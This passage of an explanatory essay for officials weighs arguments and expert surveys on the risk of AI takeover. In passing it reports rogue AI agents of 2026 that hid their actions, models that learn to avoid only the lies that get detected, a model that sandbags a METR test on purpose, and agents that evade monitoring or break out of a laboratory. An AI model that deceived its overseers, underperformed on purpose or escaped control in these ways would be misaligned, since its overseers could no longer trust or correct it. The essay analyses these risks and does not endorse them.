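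Kapoor and Narayanan think recent events support their similar "continuity hypothesis". The rogue agents of 2026 were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public learned about them, and reacted fiercely, while they were still far from able to do serious harm. Carlsmith notes that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and have largely refrained from human cloning, which also gives some reason for encouragement.

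OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Carlsmith had used the same term five years earlier and given three reasons why such warnings might not be enough:

- People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies that they would detect.
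- More capable systems can better predict what people will notice, so the warnings may become rarer even if the problem gets worse.
- Some companies or states may continue anyway, because they think the risk is lower or because they want the profit or power.

He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments were discussing the problem by the late 1960s, but emissions continued. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI incident can be immediate and easy to trace to a company. It still shows that a clear warning can fail to produce an adequate response.

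Carlsmith's second reason is a problem for the continuity hypothesis. If incidents stop, a sceptic can conclude that the safeguards work, while a believer can conclude that the systems have learned to hide. Officials therefore need evidence that does not depend on catching a system misbehaving, such as independent checks of whether monitoring would detect a deliberate attempt to evade it.

If AI takes over much of the work of improving AI, people may have only months to learn from an incident before much more capable systems arrive. LeCun's confidence depends on this not happening. Russell, by contrast, according to Hindustan Times, asked at a conference in November, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" Retaining power forever is a harder challenge than the one in premise 5, which concerns whether people correct a particular failure before it is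 too late.

Believers and informed sceptics disagree less about what to do now than their rhetoric suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan do not think the control of AI agents is a solved problem, and they are only "cautiously optimistic" that it can keep pace with capabilities. They want company liability for what AI agents do, more research on control, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves. Their main technical disagreement with many safety researchers is about emphasis. They would put additional money into control, which limits what an agent can do whatever its goals, before alignment, which tries to give it the right goals.

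### The objection about present harms

The complaint that talk of AI takeover distracts from present harms is about priorities and does not challenge any of the five premises, but critics often combine it with doubts about the risk itself. In an interview with Cerf (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026), the machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. He does not mind if people discuss it occasionally, but he thinks it is very harmful for technology, young people and whole countries when it dominates public debate. Calling superintelligence science fiction casts doubt on premise 1, but his claim about the harm done by the debate could be true even if he were wrong about superintelligence.

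To assess the effects of attention to takeover risk, an official would need to know what it displaced, such as whether a ministry moved inspectors away from fraud or a legislature dropped a bill on discrimination to make time for one on superintelligence. Some measures address both present harms and takeover risk. A rule that makes companies liable for their agents would apply to an agent that empties a customer's bank account as well as one that breaks out of a laboratory.

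### Multiplying the premises

If all five premises have to be true, it is tempting to give each a probability and multiply. Suppose that an official thinks each premise is 90 per cent likely and that they are independent, so that the truth of one does not affect the others:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59, or 59 per cent

At 50 per cent each, the result is very different:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent

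The calculation is a useful check on an argument that sounds convincing at every step. Its result is also sensitive to the probabilities assigned to the premises. Neither person considers any premise unlikely, yet their results differ by a factor of almost 20.

Carlsmith used this method with his six premises. He gave 65 per cent to the first, that the relevant systems will be feasible by 2070, and 80 per cent to the second, that there will be strong incentives to build them. Together these come to 52 per cent. His original total was about 5 per cent, which implies roughly 10 per cent for the other four combined. By May 2022 he had raised his total to more than 10 per cent. He describes the numbers as subjective and unstable, and people disagree about whether such figures should be called probabilities.

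The main problem with the simple calculation is that the premises are not independent. An AI that is good at deception is harder to detect, so premise 1 makes premise 5 more likely. Grave misalignment makes power-seeking more likely, as the bank example showed. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each premise is 90 per cent likely if it is hard and 10 per cent likely if it is easy. Each premise is then 50 per cent likely overall, but the chance that all five are true is about 30 per cent, ten times what simple multiplication gives.

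Dependence between the premises can also lower the probability that all of them are true. If very capable systems frightened governments into strict controls, premise 1 would make premise 4 less likely. If each of the five premises has a probability of 50 per cent, the chance that all five are true can be anything from zero to 50 per cent, depending on how they are related. If each has a probability of 90 per cent, that chance must be between 50 and 90 per cent.

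Multiplying the probabilities works if each is conditional, meaning it assumes the earlier premises are true. The number for premise 5 is then the probability that people fail against a capable, misaligned, power-seeking system that already has its opportunity. Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine this properly. They may give a figure that suits today's systems and so underestimate the total.

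The number of premises can also distort the final probability. People hesitate to call anything 99 per cent certain, so someone who splits an argument into ten steps will tend to get a lower figure than someone who splits it into five. But merging steps can hide how much has to go wrong, so a shorter argument is not necessarily more reliable.

Finally, the product covers only one route to the outcome. People could also lose control to an AI with no misaligned goal of its own if someone told it to evade all control. Carlsmith also notes that systems without all the abilities in his first premise might still seek power, so he treats his estimate as a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070.

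An official who wants a number should therefore ask each adviser for conditional probabilities, an estimate for the routes that the premises leave out, and a direct estimate of the outcome. If an adviser's figures are inconsistent, the official can ask which one the adviser would change and why.

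## Who is competent to judge which claim

Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do. "Inasmuch as there are experts, they are saying this is a concerning risk," she told a podcast in 2025. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reports that, to the extent that she was an expert, she was telling people to "freak out". She wanted to dispel the comforting idea that experts somewhere must have the matter under control.

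The word "inasmuch" is more useful to an official than the alarm. Nobody has seen AI takeovers succeed and fail, so nobody has experience with them the way a surgeon has experience with operations. But some people know a lot about parts of the question. Barnes, for example, knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities, which bears on premise 1, that AI will become capable enough. This expertise gives her no special authority on how a government would respond to a warning, which is part of premise 5.

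### Choosing between experts without being one

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree when the layperson cannot check either one's claims. He lists five sources of evidence:

1. The arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other.
2. The number of other experts who agree with each.
3. What people who know the field think of each expert's competence, including formal qualifications.
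4. Interests and biases that might distort each expert's view.
5. Each expert's track record.

Officials can rarely judge a technical argument on its content, but they can see how experts respond to each other. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who only repeats a claim. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence of expertise, because well-coached witnesses give them too. Officials have more reason to trust people who set out the objections to their own view, as Carlsmith does, or admit a specific mistake, as Kapoor and Narayanan did about cybersecurity.

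Counting how many experts hold a view works only if they are at least partly independent of one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, a thousand followers add no evidence beyond his own opinion. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to call a risk real when it is real as when it is not. An official who started at even odds should move to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent, after she calls the risk real. If a second expert, equally reliable and fully independent, agrees, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If the second expert would have repeated her view whether or not it was true, the odds stay at 2 to 1.

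In symbols, expert Y adds something to expert X's belief in a hypothesis H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

An expert who got an idea from someone else can still add support for it, provided that he looked for flaws and would have had some chance of finding them. An official should ask advisers what they checked for themselves. Ten researchers who all rely on Bostrom's reasoning about instrumental convergence provide little more evidence on that point than one would, and the same is true of ten who all rely on LeCun's view of language models.

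Qualifications help less than usual. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Hinton and Bengio take the risk seriously and LeCun does not, so an official cannot use the award to choose between them.

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence of which experts to trust. Most people in 2000 could not have worked out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Predictions about AI also become easy to check once their date arrives, and an official can look for them in an adviser's old papers and interviews. But a good record of predicting what AI can do doesn't show that the person understands governments, and nobody has a record on takeover itself.

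*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* criticises this approach and questions whether it reliably leads people to better justified judgements. The criticism has some force for AI, where the signs often conflict. But the paper also acknowledges that laypeople have little hope of settling a technical issue directly, so an official who gave up on the tests would have little else to go on. The tests can help an official adjust how much weight to give an adviser, but they are seldom good enough to settle which adviser is right.

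### Experience, feedback and the limits of a field

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work fluently with its practitioners, usually gained through long contact with them. They returned to interactional expertise in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) to clarify what is essential to it. A civil servant who has spent years talking to machine-learning researchers may be able to spot a weak answer without ever having trained a model. An office that has to combine advice from several fields needs at least one person with this kind of expertise.

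Contributory expertise does not require a degree. Collins and Evans re-examine Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, who dealt with government scientists after fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills. The farmers knew things about their land and flocks that the scientists did not. Similarly, the person who runs a hospital's computer network may know better than any AI professor whether the night staff would notice a strange login.

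Collins and Evans also want to separate expertise from political rights. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that getting AI's benefits sooner would not justify even a 1 per cent risk of takeover, and that she expected most people to agree. Her work may help her estimate the risk, but it doesn't entitle her to more say than anyone else in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when people should trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for studying experts' errors and Klein for their successes, yet they agreed on two conditions. The environment must have patterns regular enough to learn, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through practice and feedback. Experienced firefighters can meet both conditions. People who pick shares or predict politics decades ahead generally do not, however confident they feel.

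Engineers who train AI models often find out within days whether they were right, so their hunches about the next experiment deserve some trust. They have had no such feedback on their hunches about takeover. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts are prone to much the same biases. This seems too harsh as a general rule, since experienced firefighters also work under uncertainty and presumably judge fires better than novices do, but it is a fair warning about any judgement on which the expert has had no feedback.

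Experts can also make claims outside their field without noticing. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls this epistemic trespassing, and notes that it is hard to avoid because many important questions belong to several fields. Russell told AFP, as The Standard reported, that an out-of-control AI could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or hack early-warning systems to persuade people to start a nuclear war. He is an authority on AI, but judging whether robots could make the pathogens takes a biologist, and judging whether a false alarm would lead to a launch takes someone who knows nuclear command. LeCun also trespasses when he argues from evolution that machines will have no drive to dominate. Either man may be right, but an official should not give these claims as much weight as their claims about AI itself.

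Some questions cannot be settled by experts in any field. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term "trans-science" for questions that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was the effect of very low doses of radiation, which an experiment could detect only with an impractically large number of mice. The probability of AI takeover by 2035 is trans-scientific, since no experiment available today could measure it. Abbass is therefore right that the percentages are not scientific measurements. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that officials who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements. Weinberg thought that scientists should at least make clear where the science ends, and an official can ask every adviser to do so.

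### Which group knows what

These tests give different results for the eight groups an official is most likely to consult. The groups overlap, since many safety researchers train models and many work for developers.

| Group | What they know well | Where they get feedback | Where they lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How models learn, and where current methods fail | Experiments, often within days or weeks | Capabilities a decade ahead |
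| AI safety researchers | How goals go wrong, and how models evade oversight | Experiments on current models | Whether small failures will become grave |
| Developers' staff | Unreleased models, internal incidents and what agents can access | Daily use and internal tests | Systems much more capable than their own |
| Security specialists | How intruders get in and hide, and how defenders find them | Real and staged attacks, except those that nobody detects | Attackers far more capable than people |
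| Forecasters | How to weigh evidence and state probabilities | Questions that resolve within months or a few years | Distant events without precedent |
| Risk analysts | How separate faults combine into accidents | Failures in older industries | Failure rates for AI systems |
| Social scientists | How companies, states and the public respond to incentives and warnings | Past policies and crises, though the lessons are slow and disputed | Responses to very fast technical change |
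| Philosophers | Whether a conclusion follows, and what its terms mean | Criticism from colleagues | Almost any prediction about real systems |

Premise 1 is that AI will gain the capabilities to defeat human countermeasures. Machine-learning researchers know most about what current methods can do, and developers' staff see new models before anyone else. LeCun's doubts about language models are well within his field. But many AI researchers have never defended a network, so security specialists are better placed to judge whether a system with uneven abilities could get past the defenders. Nobody in these groups has had much feedback on predictions ten years ahead. Forecasters have had some feedback on shorter-term predictions, and researchers have measured the forecasters' accuracy.

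Safety researchers have the most relevant experience of premise 2, that some systems will have goals that conflict with human intentions. They can find out within days whether an agent cheats on a test, but not yet whether such conflicts will become grave in far more capable systems. Other machine-learning researchers understand the training methods, but many of those surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) barely knew the safety field's central concepts. The safety researchers surveyed were slightly less familiar with machine learning than the others were. An official who hears only one group will probably miss something the other takes for granted.

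Philosophers are useful on premise 3, which says that systems with such goals will seek power or resist control. Thorstad, for example, noticed without training a model that "power would help" does not imply "it will seek enough power to disempower humanity". However, a bad philosophical argument can survive for decades because no observation exposes the flaw. A mathematician can check a theorem about power-seeking but cannot tell from the proof whether real systems fit its assumptions. An official needs safety researchers to investigate that by looking for power-seeking in actual models, though weak models may not show it.

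Fame in AI research is least relevant to judging premise 4, that people will give such systems the opportunity to succeed. Developers' staff know what their agents can access, and security specialists can check whether the restrictions work. Companies that buy the agents know what their employees actually let the agents do. Economists and other social scientists can say how competition affects caution. Much of this knowledge is regularly tested against results, so confident disagreement about today's systems is a reason to check the facts. It is harder to predict how much access people will give later systems, and the engineers have no special insight into that.

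Judging premise 5, that people will not correct the problem in time, takes two kinds of expertise. Security specialists and safety researchers can judge whether anyone would detect a system that was working against its operators. Even they may not find out when they are wrong. Barnes gave 80,000 Hours the example of a model that recognises one of METR's tests and deliberately does a mediocre job. She did not think this likely at the time, but the result would look the same as that of a model that really was mediocre. Social scientists and risk analysts can judge whether companies and governments would act on a warning. They can draw on nuclear accidents and financial crises, though the hazard itself did not try to avoid detection in any of those.

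A p(doom) estimate combines answers to all of these questions. An official who receives one from an adviser should ask which premises the adviser knows first-hand and whose judgment they are relying on for the rest.

### Interests on every side

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for studies sponsored by drug companies. This difference does not necessarily mean that anyone lied. The companies may have funded trials of more promising drugs, or the researchers may have given their sponsors the benefit of the doubt. A layperson who could not understand the trials could still learn something from knowing who sponsored them.

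The most obvious interest in AI is financial, but staff who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI may gain from either alarm or reassurance, so an official has to ask how a particular statement benefits the person making it. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet may have made the company's technology sound powerful, but it also made the company sound unprepared, so it seems an unlikely claim to invent for marketing.

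Critics of the companies have interests too. Safety researchers often depend on funders who already take the risk seriously, and their field would shrink if the risk turned out to be small. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models it assesses. University researchers may rely on industry for money and computing power, and a strict law could hold up their work. Goldman worries most about a bias that a whole field shares. A research community that competes for funding may habitually overstate its evidence to outsiders, who will then find that every expert in the field agrees.

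Concern for reputation can bias people on both sides. Someone who has told large audiences that AI will kill everyone, or that only fools believe this, will find it embarrassing to change their mind. Social scientists and philosophers may have no shares in an AI company, but they too can build a career on a contrarian or fashionable view.

People also choose their field. Suppose 1,000 students hear the argument that AI could take control from humanity, 100 find it convincing, and only those 100 become safety researchers. A later poll of safety researchers would find almost complete agreement, even though 900 of the students who heard the argument were not convinced. Conversely, if the people who are most worried refuse to build advanced AI, or resign as Coxon did, those who remain will be calmer than the evidence alone would make them. Self-selection does not show that either group is wrong.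 Many people who study epidemics chose the field because they were worried about a real danger.

Testimony carries less weight when the witness has a personal stake in the matter, because the witness then has a reason to say the same thing whether or not it is true. Suppose an official starts with a 10 per cent probability that a system is dangerous. A disinterested adviser would warn about 90 per cent of dangerous systems and 30 per cent of safe ones. Her warning is three times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe, so it raises the probability to 25 per cent. An adviser who profits from alarm would warn about 90 per cent of dangerous systems and 60 per cent of safe ones, so his warning raises the probability to only 14 per cent. If he would warn about every system, the probability stays at 10 per cent.

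Even then, it doesn't fall below 10 per cent. People who say "they only want to sell shares" have given a reason to ignore the warning, but no reason to think the system is safe. A witness's interests also matter less when others can check the evidence. If a company publishes the logs of an incident, outside engineers can examine them, although they should still ask what the company left out.

### The physicists and the collider

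In 2008 a few critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a microscopic black hole that might swallow the Earth. The physicists best able to assess this claim were also the ones who most wanted to use the machine. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law professor's study of the dispute, reports that nearly 9,000 physicists were officially involved in experiments at CERN, the laboratory that built the collider. Everyone who wrote the two main papers on the black-hole danger had ties to CERN. Johnson writes that there would have been a huge scandal if a drug company had relied on a safety review like that.

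The critics went to court, but no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe by the time Johnson wrote. A Swiss court dismissed their case because CERN had immunity by treaty. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Judge Helen Gillmor found that the American government was not involved enough in the project for her court to have jurisdiction, though she wrote that the debate concerned more than just physicists. A German case was still open in early 2009.

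He doubts that the usual legal tests would have helped much if one had tried. American judges may ask whether scientists generally accept an expert's theory, but the plaintiffs' complaint was that those scientists had misjudged the risk. Judges may also ask whether the theory can be tested, but the test was the experiment that the plaintiffs wanted to stop. Almost every expert witness also had a personal stake, because those who thought the machine dangerous feared for their lives, while those who thought it safe might fear for their careers if they said otherwise.

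Cost-benefit analysis was no better. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had tried it on an earlier collider on Long Island, with an assumed one-in-a-million chance of disaster over ten years:

$2.1 billion in benefits − $1.7 billion in costs − (1/1,000,000 × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

Posner admitted that his figure for the annual benefit was arbitrary. Johnson replaced that figure and the value of human life with guesses he considered equally reasonable, and calculated a gain of $1.1 billion. An official who sees a similar calculation for AI should change the weakest assumptions and check whether the answer still holds.

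Johnson suggests that courts look at what they can understand, which is how scientists come to make mistakes. He has four questions for a judge:

- Could the underlying theory be wrong?
- Could the researchers have made errors in their data, assumptions or calculations?
- Could groupthink or neglect have misled them?
- Could ambition or self-interest have biased them?

An official who cannot check an AI company's mathematics can still ask who reviewed its safety assessment and what happened to staff who disagreed with it. Questions like these proved useful after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, when investigators concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that damaged the shuttle.

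The physicists' reassurance was also partly a value judgement. According to Johnson, four of them had called a one-in-5,000 risk of the Long Island collider destroying the Earth "comfortable". People with no stake in the experiments might well disagree, so an official who is told there is "no significant risk" should always ask for a number.

Johnson thought that disaster was very unlikely. The collider has since run for years without harming anyone, so its builders were apparently right despite their conflict of interest. They had two advantages that AI researchers lack when assessing superintelligent machines. Their theories had passed many tests, and cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars.

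Insiders at CERN vouched for the machine almost unanimously, whereas some of the most alarming statements about AI come from people who build it. An official who gives insiders' views less weight for being too reassuring therefore has to decide person by person whether that applies. A proposal by Francesco Calogero, a physicist whom Johnson cites, could work for AI too. One team would assess the danger as objectively as possible, while another would do its best to prove that the experiment was dangerous.

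### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a report on the collider puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. The authors of the report may have made a mistake, and the chance of that is usually much higher than one in a billion. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

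P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues assume for illustration that one such argument in 1,000 is flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the overall risk. Adding the report's own estimate of one in a billion barely changes that total, which is about a thousand times the report's figure.

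The true rate of flawed arguments may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite research on a large database of biomedical papers, which estimated that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

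Ord and colleagues separate an argument's theory, model and calculations to find where it might fail. For an asteroid, the theory is gravity, the model is the set of bodies and measurements to include, and the calculation gives the chance of a collision. All three have to hold, so if each is 99 per cent reliable, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument is about 97 per cent reliable. For AI, the theory is often the weakest part, because researchers have no settled account of how training produces goals.

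If an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be even lower, but there is far more room for it to be higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) similarly argues that the upper limit on the collider's risk came mostly from the chance that the safety assessment was flawed.

A more serious worry is that critics could use this reasoning to block anything, since every argument might be flawed. But they also have to say how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument failed. If a proof that a toaster cannot destroy the world turned out to be faulty, the toaster would still be harmless. A related problem, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", is that someone can demand almost any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far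 from tiny. This answers the objection only if those estimates have a sound basis, because a mugger can also claim a high probability.

The correction matters most for people who are nearly certain that catastrophe will or won't happen, and makes little difference to an adviser who already puts the risk at 10 per cent. Field mentions that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Suppose that each man's argument has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 10 per cent if it were. Yampolskiy's estimate would fall to about 81 per cent and LeCun's would rise to 2 per cent. They would still disagree widely, but a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe calls for a very different policy from a zero chance.

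Officials will face the same problem when a developer claims that its agents almost certainly cannot escape. A second, independent argument helps a great deal. If the case for the agent's isolation and the case for its monitoring software each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. That figure is far too low if the same engineers made both cases from the same assumptions, or had the same AI model check both.

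## What surveys of researchers show

Two surveys of AI researchers asked different questions about the risks of AI, and their results are compatible even though they seem to conflict. In one, half of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad. In the other, only 3 per cent said that a threat to human existence was what worried them most. A researcher could consistently give extinction a 10 per cent chance and worry more about something else.

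### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran the best-known surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it kept nearly all of its questions the same up to 2023, so readers can compare the results over that period.

The 2023 round, described by Katja Grace and her colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question was how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered this version, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent (Kestin and Soares, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median is the middle answer when all are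 ranked by size, and the mean is the ordinary average, which a minority of very high answers can pull up. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the method. The researchers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, removed the people they had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580. On the same question as before, the median was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. When the researchers pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least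 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

The mean rose by only two percentage points in a year, so the doubling of the median does not show that researchers became twice as worried. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 1, 5 or 10, so the median can jump from one to the next when only a few people change their minds. In 2024, 51 per cent of the pooled answers were 10 per cent or higher. If two more people in every hundred had said 5 instead of 10, the median would have fallen below 10 per cent, probably back to 5.

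The question also differs from the one an official needs to answer. It covers extinction through misuse as well as loss of control. It sets no date, and it leaves out a loss of control that people eventually reverse after enormous harm. The 10 per cent is therefore not the researchers' estimate of the probability of losing control of AI, which could be higher or lower.

The researchers also disagreed about what to do. Portfolio reports that 34 per cent would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34 per cent if it developed more slowly, and 29 per cent if the pace stayed the same. They agreed more about research, with 72 per cent wanting more work on AI safety. An official could cite the survey to support a budget for safety research, but not to support a pause in AI development.

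Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. If that difference holds among researchers generally, a survey of academic authors may understate how many researchers expect AI to improve very quickly, though 25 interviews are too few to estimate by how much.

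The answers also predate the Hugging Face attack by more than a year. In one of the few polls since the attack, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40 per cent wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. This is close to the 34 per cent in the AI Impacts survey, but the samples and questions differ too much to show whether the attack changed many minds.

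### Different people and different questions

Four other surveys are often cited in the debate or are closely relevant to it. Karanam describes a University College London survey in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views. The organisers of a summit on existential risk polled leading figures in AI safety in February 2026. Field, whose survey of experts' knowledge was mentioned earlier, also asked them which claims about the risk they accepted.

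| Survey | Who answered | What the question was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Authors in six leading AI venues; about 10% of those invited replied | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment? | Median 10% |
| Karanam | AI researchers in more than 90 countries; 3,718 answers | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
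| Summit poll, February 2026 | 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers | How likely is human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause? | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 international AI experts | How likely is each of 24 AI risks to cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030? | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
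| Field | 111 AI experts; about 10% of those invited replied | Do you agree with each of nine statements about AI? | 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

The London survey question was about people's greatest worry, so the answers cannot support Karanam's conclusion that researchers are not concerned about extinction. A homeowner may think a fire would be the worst thing that could happen to her house, and insure against it, but worry most about the mortgage. Her answer to the same question would not show how likely she thinks a fire is. Karanam herself says the value of the survey answers did not lie in their predictive power.

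The 3 per cent also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, put 3.4 per cent under "existential risk", another 4.0 per cent under "alignment and control" and 1.0 per cent under "disempowerment". All three are relevant to loss of control, and together they come to at most 8.4 per cent, since some answers had more than one label. That is not far below malicious use, the most common worry at 10.6 per cent.

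AI Impacts found something similar when it asked about concern instead of probability, so the two surveys largely agree on comparable questions. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals, even though half of the respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance.

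The summit poll has a higher median mainly because of who attended. People who think the risk is small rarely make it their career, and organisers of such events rarely invite them. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by leading proponents of those ideas, and then polled them. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading the essays. Even among these attendees, answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

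Some of that range comes from different interpretations of "disempowerment". One attendee would not apply the word to a future in which AI systems made the decisions but human preferences still had a major influence. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. The median of 25 per cent reflects the beliefs of a particular professional community, and does not confirm or refute the 10 per cent from the much broader AI Impacts sample.

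The Delphi study set a much lower bar for catastrophe than the other surveys, which makes its results look the most alarming. It counted any event that caused a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that in 2005. By this definition, the experts gave each of 18 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. An expert could think that AI will probably cause such a loss through fraud or unemployment and still regard AI takeover as fantasy. The experts gave lower estimates for a scenario in which governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. Only five risks then stayed above 10 per cent, among them dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power.

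### Tools or agents

Field tried to find out why researchers disagree and identified two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future systems will have no goals of their own, and that people can always switch them off. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

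Field's correlations show which beliefs tend to go together, but many respondents hold a mixture from both sides. For example, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. This is reasonable, since a person can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and also that engineers should work on it.

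People who hold the two views also differ in how much they know about AI safety. Of the experts surveyed, 63 per cent had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's idea about why AI might seek power, and 21 per cent knew the idea at least fairly well. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all, which is a good reason for officials to check a survey's tables before quoting its abstract.

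Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but his evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in knowledge account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find an idea silly don't usually read up on it. The correlation therefore doesn't show that sceptics would change their minds if they learned more.

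He also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell on why AI might be hard to control and a news article that did not mention the risk. None of the texts clearly changed people's views. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, one might expect a clear explanation by a famous expert to have more effect, though reading a few pages is a weak test.

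The sample was also small. Most of the invitations went to researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study. Safety researchers made up 9 per cent of the sample, or about ten people. All the average scores Field reports for them are multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven answered the questions about their beliefs.

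Field's results still suggest a useful interview question. When an adviser dismisses the risk, an official can ask for the best argument that the risk is real and where that argument goes wrong. Thorstad can answer in detail. Someone who has heard the term "instrumental convergence" but doesn't know the argument behind it can't, and may be rejecting only the version of the risk shown in films. Officials should likewise ask alarmed advisers to explain how current models work.

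### The people who did not answer

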